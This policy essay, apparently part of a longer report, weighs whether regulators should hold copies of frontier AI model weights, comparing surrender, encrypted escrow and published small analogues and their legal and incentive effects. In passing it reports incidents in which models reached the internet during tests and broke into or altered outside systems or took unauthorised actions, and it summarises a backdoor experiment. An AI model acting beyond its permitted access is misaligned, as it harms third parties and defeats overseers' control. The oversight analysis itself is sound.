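Officials who receive a copy of the weights would still depend on the developer to send the right file and working code to run it. Because the developer keeps the original, they would also need a court order or some other legal power to take the model out of use, even if they discovered that it could design a nerve agent.

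### A second target for thieves

Suppose that each site holding a model has a 2 per cent chance of losing it to thieves in any year, and that the risks at different sites are independent. With two sites, the chance that at least one loses it is:

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396, or 3.96 per cent

Over five years, the chance is about 9.6 per cent with one site and 18.3 per cent with two. If the overseer's site is ten times safer than the developer's, with a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, the total risk for one year is about 2.2 per cent. The added risk therefore depends heavily on the second site's security, but no second site can reduce the total below the developer's own 2 per cent.

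The risks at the two sites may not be independent, which could lower or raise the total. If both sites use the same faulty login software, thieves who can enter one can probably enter the other. The thefts would then tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one would be closer to 2 per cent than to 3.96 per cent. Other connections add risk, because thieves could intercept the file in transit or find passwords at one site that open the other.

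The overseer's site might also attract more attackers. A site holding every leading American model would be worth far more effort to a foreign intelligence service than any one company's servers, and one theft could take all the models.

RAND has a scale for judging how well a site protects weights, which it developed partly from interviews with 32 experts in security and AI. It has five security levels:

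| Level | Attackers that the site should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or aren't after this target in particular |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hackers, in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The best state hackers, in most of the operations to which they give top priority |

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and Reuters could not verify the report. But the report fits what Anthropic has said about itself. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August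 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

There is no sign yet that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the same findings. Anthropic told the press that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work.

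Governments don't publish similar ratings for their own networks, and their record is mixed. In 2016, an employee of the US Central Intelligence Agency stole a large part of its collection of hacking tools. The agency discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing the material the following year, and estimated its size at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper estimate equals the size of 17 models of 2 terabytes each. In July 2025, hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department. The department, which would receive weights under S. 2938, said the effects were small.

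A government might still protect a copy better than a company can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that companies could not protect the most advanced AI from foreign states without the government's help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top of RAND's scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, sets out a first version of the requirements for data centres. If the government built such a data centre, though, the best use for it would be to protect the developer's original as well, because thieves could otherwise attack the company instead.

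The safety of the officials' copy also depends on what they do with it. RAND notes that a commercial model has to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate it. A stored copy has no customers, so officials could keep it on disconnected drives in a guarded vault. But if they want to test the model every week, they have to keep it on many running chips, with engineers going in and out. Unlimited testing is the main advantage of surrender over deposit, but it requires this setup, which is riskier than offline storage.

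None of this applies to models whose weights are already public. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of them, and an overseer can download one like anyone else.

### Misuse, accidents and trade secrets

Whoever holds a usable copy can run the model as well as examine it as evidence. Evaluators often want a version without safeguards, and a model that can find software weaknesses for a safety test can also find them for an intelligence agency. This matters in the United States because the director of the National Security Agency, which also breaks into foreign networks, decides which models the June 2026 executive order covers.

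A law could limit the copy to testing, but enforcing the limit would be difficult. The company's logs would record what officials did on its servers, but on the government's own machines, someone independent would have to keep the logs, and a court or legislative committee would need the right to read them. Surrender would also give the government copies of models from companies that refuse to let the military or the police use them for certain purposes. Supporters of surrender can fairly reply that agencies already buy AI models and don't need a register to misuse them, but that applies only to companies that are willing to sell.

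Accidents could also happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two sets of incidents with models that evaluators were deliberately running without cyber safeguards. In the first, a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up let Claude models reach the internet and break into real computer systems. In the second, the UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took unauthorised actions. Evaluators with remote access to a model could cause the same sort of accident, but when the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can at least notice and switch it off.

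Running a large model also takes equipment. Thirty-two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each should be enough for a 2-terabyte model, and at $2 an hour each they would cost about $560,000 a year. Fine-tuning takes more chips, because a common method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each weight. Retraining all of the model's one trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, or 200 chips. A national government can afford this for a few models. It may have more trouble finding engineers who can get each company's private software to work on unfamiliar machines, especially since those engineers could earn much more at the company.

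Developers would worry about their trade secrets too, but refusing to hand over the weights protects only some of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can pass on algorithmic know-how. An inspector who spends a month at the company might therefore learn more about its methods than an official who has only the weights. The trade-secret concern is much stronger when an overseer also demands the training code and data, as S. 2938 would allow.

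Some opponents of that bill have a different objection. In Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, Dean Ball, who favours regulating companies instead of models, calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". His objection is mainly to making developers comply before they can launch a product, and it would apply equally to a law under which officials inspected every model at the company's offices and never took a copy.

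### What American law might allow

A developer fighting a demand for its weights in an American court could argue that the government was taking its property or violating its freedom of speech. The property argument looks stronger.

Weights can qualify as a trade secret if they are valuable because other people don't have them and the company makes reasonable efforts to keep them secret. Handing them to a regulator in confidence wouldn't normally end that protection. A federal law also makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, but the punishment comes after the leak, when the secret may already be worthless.

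The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets that a pesticide maker had given the Environmental Protection Agency to register its products. The outcome depended on the law in force when the company submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed that such data would stay confidential, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking that required payment. After 1978, companies knew that the agency could use and disclose some of their data, and those that still filed had accepted this in exchange for permission to sell a dangerous product.

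This helps a registration scheme that states its terms clearly before developers join, but a later case is less helpful. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop, and argued that they had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court refused to treat ordinary selling as a special benefit that the government could grant in return for property, and remarked that raisins, unlike pesticides, are a healthy snack. A court would therefore have to decide whether permission to sell a frontier model is a special benefit, as with pesticides, or whether selling one is ordinary trade, as with raisins. The government could cite the model that attacked Hugging Face as good evidence of danger, but a developer could respond that most people use its products to write emails.

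The closest precedent may be a dispute in which the US Copyright Office demanded free copies of books from a small publisher, Valancourt Books, and threatened fines. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was an unconstitutional taking, because the publisher got nothing in return. It held its copyrights whether or not it sent the books. A registration scheme would at least give developers permission to operate in return for their weights. The publisher also had to give up physical books, whereas a developer that sends a copy of its weights still has them. But if the government's copy leaked, the weights could lose most of their value, and the developer might claim billions of dollars.

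*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that people write to train and run models, but not the weights. It compares weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a case about encryption software, the Ninth Circuit protected source code, which programmers read and discuss, but didn't extend this protection to object code. Weights are also instructions to a machine, and people don't discuss them individually.

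The comparison is sensible, but judges haven't settled the question. The *Bernstein* decision isn't binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then changed its rules. Other courts have held that code can be both functional and expressive. Mark and Scher, one of whom works at MIRI, were mainly considering limits on releasing models. A company forced to hand over its weights would instead complain that the government was compelling it to speak. If Mark and Scher's analysis is right, a demand for the weights alone would be easier to defend in court than one that included the training code.

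### Locking the copy away

Deposit avoids many of these problems because the third party stores the file without being able to use it. The developer encrypts the weights with a long random number, the key, and then splits the key among several holders. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a neat way to do this in 1979. To let any two of three holders recover the key:

1. Suppose the key is 42. The developer picks another number at random, say 5, and draws the line y = 42 + 5x.
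2. Each holder gets one point on the line: 47 at x = 1, 52 at x = 2, or 57 at x = 3.
3. Any two points determine the line, and the line gives the key at x = 0.
4. A single point reveals nothing, because a line can pass through that point and any possible key.

Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, but the principle is the same.

The three holders could be the developer, the regulator and a court. The regulator and the court could then open the file together if the developer had disappeared or refused to cooperate, but neither could open it alone. If the developer's share were always necessary, the developer could make the evidence unreadable by losing that share, which is only a few lines of text.

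A thief would have to steal the encrypted file and at least two of the three shares. If the file and each share have an independent 2 per cent chance of being stolen each year, the yearly chance of losing the model this way is about 1 in 42,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a usable copy. The developer's original would then be by far the greater risk.

The independence of the key holders matters as much as the mathematics. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device with a spare key that would let police listen in when they had legal authority. Two agencies would each have held half of every spare key, but both belonged to the executive branch, which also wanted to listen. The plan met fierce opposition, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the part of the chip that gave police access. The government eventually dropped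 the plan.

Encryption that is secure today may also be broken later. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describes "harvest now, decrypt later", in which spies collect encrypted files and wait until they have the technology to read them. In December 2026, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies were a significant threat to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one. A depositary should therefore use the newest encryption standards and guard the encrypted file almost as carefully as an unencrypted one. The risk falls a little with time, because a model that is exceptional today may be ordinary in five years, but instructions for making a pathogen would still be dangerous.

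An encrypted file could also be junk, and nobody would know until they needed it. Before the developer encrypts the weights, an inspector should check that their hash matches the one in the register and watch the model run. The deposit should include the software that runs the model. Every year or so, the holders could unlock one old deposit in a secure room to test the procedure.

A court order seems a better way to release the file than an automatic rule, such as one that unlocks the model after any serious incident. An automatic rule is quick and gives officials little room for abuse, but if reporting an incident means giving up the weights, developers have a strong reason to report fewer incidents. To get a court order, the regulator would have to show a judge what it wanted to find out and why access on the developer's own servers wouldn't be enough. The developer could object, though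 in an emergency the judge could hear the objection after the release. The order should specify who may use the model, for how long, and when they must delete the unlocked copy, because once the holders have combined their shares, the file is as easy to steal as any other.

### Precedents for deposits

Companies have deposited valuable secrets with third parties for decades. In software escrow, a supplier deposits a program's source code with an agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program, so that a customer who depends on it can keep its systems running. The agent may also check in advance that the deposited code produces the program. A scheme for model weights could copy these release conditions and checks. But developers would have less choice about depositing their weights than software suppliers, who agree to escrow to win customers. A leak from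 software escrow also mostly hurts the supplier, while leaked weights could hurt people who had nothing to do with the contract.

The US Copyright Office doesn't require a working copy to register a computer program, because it only needs to identify the program. The owner of a long program can submit the first 25 and last 25 pages of source code and black out trade secrets, provided that more than half of the material stays readable. This is a good precedent for protecting secrets during registration, although a hash is better if the aim is only to identify a model. It is a poor precedent for testing, because a model with large parts missing wouldn't run.

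Patent law has dealt with deposits of microorganisms, which are closer to a model. An inventor has to describe an invention well enough for other experts to reproduce it, but a written description may not be enough if the invention involves a new microorganism, so the inventor deposits a living sample. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, a sample at one approved depositary counts in every member country. The depositary tests whether the sample is alive and keeps it for at least 30 years. It can supply samples only to people with a legal right to them.

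Model weights are similar in that no written description can replace them. The rule about a single deposit would be useful too. If three governments each demanded their own copy, the weights would be held at four sites, including the developer's. If each site had a 2 per cent risk of theft per year, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be about 7.8 per cent. With one shared depositary it would be about 4 per cent, though the United States and China are unlikely to agree on where to put it.

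The comparison with patent deposits fails because a patent gives the depositor protection that an AI developer would lack. An inventor with a patent has the right to stop other people from using the invention, so letting them have samples carries less risk. A developer whose weights leaked could sue a competitor in the same country but could do very little about a foreign intelligence service.

### Publishing a small relative

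*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different compromise. The developer would keep its large model private but, within one to three months of deploying it, publish the weights of an analogue with 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters. For a model with one trillion parameters, the analogue would have between 5 billion and 50 billion. It would have a similar design, and the developer would train it on the same data and partly on the large model's outputs. Anyone could then examine how the analogue works.

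The estimated cost of an analogue with 8 billion parameters is $92,759, of which $70,053 is for the initial training. This looks too low if the analogue has to learn from all the same data. The estimate allows 5,700 chip-hours for training, enough to process only about 170 billion tokens if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Using all 20 trillion tokens of a large training set would take about 670,000 chip-hours, or $1.3 million at $2 an hour, which is still a small expense for a frontier developer.

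It is harder to know how much studying a small model reveals about a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, rely partly on an experiment by one of their own team. The researchers planted a backdoor in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a change to its activations that almost always stopped the backdoor from working. They then translated this change for two larger models with backdoors, of 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The backdoors in the larger models had worked nearly every time, but with the change they worked less than 5 per cent of the time.

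This is encouraging for people who develop safety methods, but the largest model in the experiment was only six times the size of the smallest. At the lower limit, the original would be 200 times the size of its analogue. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in frontier-scale models, and this is the behaviour that most worries regulators. The original might be able to plan a cyberattack even if the analogue can't. If somebody tampered with the original after its initial training, the analogue might show no trace of it.

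Nobody can recall a published analogue's weights once people have downloaded them, which is also a risk. Upadhyay and colleagues would have developers check each analogue for dangerous uses before publishing it, but one that learned from the large model's outputs could have picked up some hazardous knowledge. A developer could reduce the risk of spreading that knowledge by giving the analogue only to the overseer and approved researchers, who could practise their methods on it and then use the ones that worked when inspecting the full model.

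## How do entry conditions affect who takes part?

Demanding the weights gives developers a good reason to stay off the register, and officials learn little about those that do. How much a government can ask for depends mostly on what a company would lose by refusing. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed compulsory testing of frontier models, but neither proposed giving the government a copy of the weights to keep. Developers that publish their weights lose almost nothing by handing over a copy, so the difficulty with them is testing the models before publication.

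### When joining pays

A developer will usually join a scheme if:

benefits of joining + expected penalty avoided > compliance cost + expected loss from disclosure

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a leak of its weights would cost a developer $5 billion, and that giving the overseer a copy adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a leak:

1% × $5 billion = $50 million a year

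Suppose also that dealing with the scheme costs $5 million a year and registration brings in $20 million of extra profit. Joining then costs this developer $55 million and earns it $20 million, so it will join only if it expects to avoid a penalty of more than $35 million a year. These figures are hypothetical, but real fines can be compared with them.

| What happens if the developer refuses | Expected penalty per year | Does it join? |
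|---|---|---|
| A certain fine of $1,000 a day, as in New York | $365,000 | No |
| A certain fine of $1 million a day, the minimum under S. 2938 | $365 million | Yes |
| The same fine, with a 5% chance of enforcement | $18.25 million | No |
| A ban that would cost $2 billion in profit, with a 5% chance of enforcement | $100 million | Yes |

New York's fine couldn't make this developer surrender its weights, but the state asks only for a form, which costs very little to complete. Refusing wouldn't save the company its share of the regulator's costs either, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* says the state can recover the unpaid share on top of the fine.

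A fixed fine matters less as a company grows, but a ban on operating costs it more because it loses more sales. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could pay $365 million a year with less than 2 per cent of that revenue. New York's law forbids large developers to operate without filing, but if the state only ever collects $1,000 a day, they can in effect pay a small fee to operate without filing.

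Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched them off for every customer. Whatever prompted that order, developers now have reason to fear that something they show the government could lead to another one. This fear is a drawback of the rule, whether developers must hand over their weights or only let the government inspect them.

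The rule also leaves out harm to other people. If a thief used leaked weights to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm. A developer might therefore agree to let its weights be copied when this would do the public more harm than good, or refuse an inspection that would greatly benefit the public.

### Depth and coverage

Developers differ in how much they could lose, so a voluntary scheme that asks for more will usually attract fewer of them. Suppose there are ten developers. Four would join a scheme that reveals 90 per cent of what matters about each member, and nine would join one that reveals 60 per cent:

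- deeper scheme: 4 × 0.9 = 3.6
- lighter scheme: 9 × 0.6 = 5.4

By this measure the lighter scheme is 50 per cent better. But the sum treats all ten developers as equally dangerous. Suppose instead that one developer accounts for half of the total risk and the other nine share the rest equally, at about 5.6 per cent each. If the risky one is the only developer that refuses the lighter scheme, that scheme covers:

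50% × 0.6 = 30% of the risk

Now suppose that the risky developer would join the deeper scheme, perhaps because the government makes its contracts depend on it. With three of the others, that scheme covers:

(50% + 3 × 5.6%) × 0.9 ≈ 60% of the risk

The deeper scheme is now twice as good as the lighter one. If the risky developer refused to join either, the deeper scheme would cover only 20 per cent and the lighter one would again be the better one. Knowing which developers are missing is therefore more useful than knowing how many are.

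Developers that don't take part are unlikely to be typical. A company that has ignored a bad test result has more to lose from an inspection than one that hasn't. But a careful company may also refuse to hand over its weights because it doubts that the overseer can protect them.

The 40 per cent that the lighter scheme misses might also be what matters most. If the scheme relies on queries, inspectors could miss dangerous knowledge that retraining would bring out. Officials can reduce this problem by asking every developer for documents and a fingerprint of the weights, then closely inspecting only those whose entries look worrying.

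### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Arms control negotiators have faced a similar problem for a century. Inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to plan an attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this problem to explain why rivals rarely agree to arm less, although they could often save money by doing so. Countries spent $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of the world's output. Coe and Vaynman consider fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation, because a country could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors look everywhere.

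Their model has one country that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out a small discount for waiting, the first country keeps its promise if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring country detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. New weapons are visible, so the bracket is the total chance that cheating comes to light. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is what the cheater gains from having the weapons instead of being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt.

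Take S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, again as hypothetical numbers. If λ is 10 per cent:

- the temptation to cheat is 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8
- the expected punishment is (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 20 = 2 + 18τ
- τ must therefore be at least 6 ÷ 18, or about 33 per cent

If the country can arm faster, with λ at 20 per cent, the same calculation gives a minimum of 87.5 per cent.

Suppose monitoring that catches more than 60 per cent of attempts would reveal so many military secrets that the monitoring country would rather attack than keep the agreement. In the first case, the two countries could agree on any detection rate between 33 and 60 per cent, but in the second, no rate would work, even though both would be better off with a deal.

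How bad this conflict is depends on which other secrets lie close to what the inspectors want to see. Factories that make material for nuclear bombs are large and few, so inspectors can check them without going anywhere else. But checking that nobody is turning the material into bombs could mean visiting many military bases.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors could never fully reassure the outside world, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited their largest warships, partly because spies could count them without inspections.

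The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending this conflict caused, and governments had other reasons to refuse deals. But the cases make it hard to believe that an honest country will always welcome inspectors.

### Rival states and rival companies

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this reasoning to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare their largest AI training runs in advance. To check the declarations, monitors might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how the chips are connected and what traffic passes between them. From this, monitors could also work out how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis and which buildings are used for secret work.

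Better technology might not solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new monitoring tools can make agreement harder if they also make espionage more effective. For example, Daley describes records that look harmless individually but, over a long series, reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. The other side could store them and analyse them later with better AI. He would require "filterability", meaning that monitors can separate evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected side can check what they kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

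Even with perfect filtering, not everyone would agree to take part. A country that expects its lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage has little reason to warn its rival about its next training run.

Handing over weights is harder to accept than other entry conditions because an inspector who takes a copy of the weights has the model, whereas one who counts missiles leaves them in their silos. Rival states are therefore very unlikely to exchange copies of their best models to prove compliance, even if each would like to see the other's.

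A national register should be an easier case, since the regulator doesn't compete with the companies it oversees. A company's secrets could still reach a competitor through a leak, a contractor or an official who changes jobs. Here too, evidence for one claim can expose other secrets. The logs that confirm a claim about computing power might also reveal a year of failed experiments, while a fingerprint identifies the weights without revealing anything else. If two kinds of evidence are equally good, the regulator should ask for the one that exposes less.

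Foreign developers face both problems. Under S. 2938, a Chinese company that wanted American customers might have to send its weights to an agency of a rival government, the US Energy Department, which also looks after America's nuclear weapons.

### When silence counts as bad news

A government doesn't always need to compel disclosure. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained how silence can give a seller away. Suppose five developers have security scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each can prove its own score, but customers otherwise assume that a silent developer is average:

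1. The average of all five is 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 publish their scores.
2. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the developer with 50 publishes.
3. The average of the last two is 20, so the developer with 30 publishes.
4. Only the worst developer is silent, and its silence tells customers its score.

This works only if disclosure is a small burden. Suppose proving a score is as bad for a developer as losing 25 points. The developer with 90 still gains by publishing, and then so does the one with 70. But the developer with 50 would gain only 20 points from publishing, so it stays silent, and customers can't tell it from the two worse ones.

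Entry conditions affect how much a refusal to register reveals about a developer. A developer that refuses to give even its name and a list of its models looks as if it has something to hide. But if the register also asks for the weights, the same developer can plausibly say that it is worried about theft. Good developers will refuse for that reason too, which makes the bad ones harder to identify.

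Customers also have to care about the information, and many don't. Someone choosing a coding assistant wants to know whether it writes good code, and may not ask whether it could help a stranger make a pathogen. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, which released its most advanced open models of the time without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. The framework didn't require Meta to publish such assessments. Outsiders also can't be sure what a missing result means if they can't tell whether the developer ran the test.

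New York's published list of registered companies could put some pressure on those that haven't registered. But a company might be missing from the list because it has refused to file, because its revenue is too low, or because its models don't operate in the state. The state could help readers distinguish refusal from exemption by also naming the companies that it has asked to register and that have neither filed nor shown that they are exempt.

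### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

The companies' own proposals are a useful guide to the terms large developers might accept. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would both make outside testing compulsory, but they differ on what should happen after a bad result.

| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, before release; certified outside assessors periodically | The developer and at least one independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later |
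| What testers get | Evaluation of the model and its safeguards, with classified computers available to CAISI | The most capable models, unredacted risk reports and answers to reasonable questions |
| Copies | No request for a permanent copy | Evaluators may not copy or keep confidential information |
| Power to stop a release | None; CAISI recommends changes | Options include fines, a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on existing ones |
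| A missing evaluation | The developer may release the model if CAISI is late | Counts as a violation |
| State laws | Congress would override those on the same risks | Remain unless federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals |

Anthropic's ban on keeping confidential information probably covers weights, since the framework lists confidential intellectual property as an example. OpenAI's proposal is slightly more compatible with copying the weights, because testing on classified computers may involve installing the model there temporarily.

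Khan (2026), in a commentary that shares the title *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* with OpenAI's proposal, argues that an evaluator with no power to stop a release is close to an adviser. Letting developers release a model automatically when its evaluation is late makes this worse, because they would face the least scrutiny when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. This seems a better default for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, though OpenAI reasonably worries that an understaffed office could delay harmless products for months.

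Anthropic's version is stronger in theory, but it presents the power to block releases as a set of options. One would require the agency to go to court. Another would let it act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, rather than on its own opinion of the danger. These limits could reassure developers that cooperating won't expose them to an arbitrary shutdown.

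A company gives up very little by publishing a proposal, and OpenAI and Anthropic would both benefit from rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't. Khan describes OpenAI's proposed audits and tests as a "tollbooth" for start-ups that reach the frontier. Anthropic would apply its rules only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up would therefore pay nothing until it was quite large, but it could build a dangerous model before then.

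The terms companies have already accepted are better evidence. Anthropic says it submits its systems to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute before deployment. OpenAI points out that US companies have also signed the EU's code of practice. None of the published terms requires a company to leave a permanent copy of its model with a government, and in the American schemes the developer makes the final decision about release.

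Calling these schemes voluntary may overstate how free the companies are. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the American review "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses could face export controls or some other intervention. On this view, companies have accepted testing partly to avoid something worse, so their agreement is better evidence of which terms they can tolerate than of which they prefer.

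A developer's relations with the government also affect whether it takes part. Quartz reported that the government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A developer in that position could reasonably accept supervised testing but refuse to give the same government a copy of its model that officials could run however they liked.

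### Making it worth joining

A government that wants more participants can raise the benefits as well as the penalties. One powerful benefit is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some lawsuits if it follows the scheme. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $10 billion case. Full protection would be worth $100 million a year, twice the expected loss from surrendering the weights in the earlier example.

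A developer shielded from liability would have less reason to prevent accidents. If it could get that protection just by filing a form, the public would gain little in return. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks for that much. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", and Anthropic would not treat compliance with a federal scheme as a defence against state claims. Khan notes that OpenAI's principle still needs a legal standard, since a court would have to know whether compliance counts as evidence of reasonable care. A narrower protection might be enough to encourage honest reporting. The regulator could waive its own fines when a developer promptly reports and fixes a fault, while leaving victims free to sue.

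Government contracts are a less risky incentive. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation, and stop buying products that rely on them for sensitive work. The developer in the example would hand over its weights for about $35 million in extra yearly profit from such contracts, without any fine. But this incentive doesn't affect a company that doesn't want to sell to the government, and that might be the company officials most want to inspect.

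Mutual recognition reduces the cost of joining several schemes. If regulators accept one another's audits, as OpenAI proposes, a developer doesn't have to explain the same safeguards to each of them. The savings are much larger when schemes require the weights. If five governments each held a copy, and each copy added an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak per year, the expected loss would be about $245 million a year, compared with $50 million if only one government held a copy.

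A shared standard also gives companies one place to lobby. Khan warns that interoperable rules could make it easier for the industry to shape the standard for everyone. And if governments recognise any foreign registration, developers will register in the least demanding country. Governments should therefore recognise a foreign registration only if it required a minimum depth of testing.

Developers can also threaten to leave. Moving an office out of New York wouldn't achieve much, because the location of a company's headquarters doesn't by itself decide whether the state's law applies, according to the guide in the National Law Review. To escape the law, the company would also have to stop doing business in the state.

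Whether a developer accepts a demand for its weights depends partly on the size of the market. Suppose that handing them over carries an expected loss of $50 million. A developer that earns $30 million a year in a small country has good reason to leave, while one that earns $2 billion in a large country will probably complain and stay. A small country that makes heavy demands alone may lose access to the models and learn nothing about them, so it has more to gain from joining a larger country's scheme.

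### Developers that publish their weights

A developer that has made its weights public loses almost nothing by supplying a copy. A register that required developers to hand over their weights would therefore burden closed developers far more than open ones, even if officials thought that publishing weights was riskier than keeping them private.

An overseer also learns less from a copy of a model than the word "open" might suggest. Özcan and colleagues note that many developers release the weights but not the training data or the full code. Officials who want to know what went into a model, or which tests it failed, still have to ask the developer.

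Overseers need to make their requests before an open developer publishes its model, because the developer can't recall the weights afterwards. The most useful condition for such a developer would be testing before release, with evaluators also retraining the model as a malicious user might. Supplying a copy at that stage is a concession, because the weights are still secret, but the risk lasts only until the planned release. A developer that cancels the release would need the copy back or a reliable assurance that the overseer had deleted it.

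The American voluntary review, by contrast, apparently leaves out open models. MacCarthy criticises this using the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It is hard to see why that plan should exempt the newer model from tests that the older one would need.

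Testing an open model without its safeguards is useful because it shows what the model can do in the form criminals will use. Opponents argue that testing is pointless because users can strip the safeguards out, sometimes within minutes, but that objection applies only to tests limited to the version with safeguards.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody can enforce a ban on a file that thousands of people already have. MacCarthy replies that most users depend on hosting sites such as Hugging Face or on large cloud companies, and that US law can reach both. Enforcing a ban through these companies would probably keep the model away from ordinary businesses. It wouldn't stop a foreign government with its own data centre, or anyone whose computer can run a small model. That is another reason to test models before release.

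Open developers would also struggle with some duties that closed ones can manage. Khan points out that a developer can't observe incidents when other people run its model on their own machines, so a rule that only requires developers to report what they see would leave open models largely uncovered. Hosting sites and cloud companies could report some incidents instead. They could also ask for a registration number before hosting a large new model, which would give an open developer a reason to register even if it has no revenue and doesn't want a government contract.
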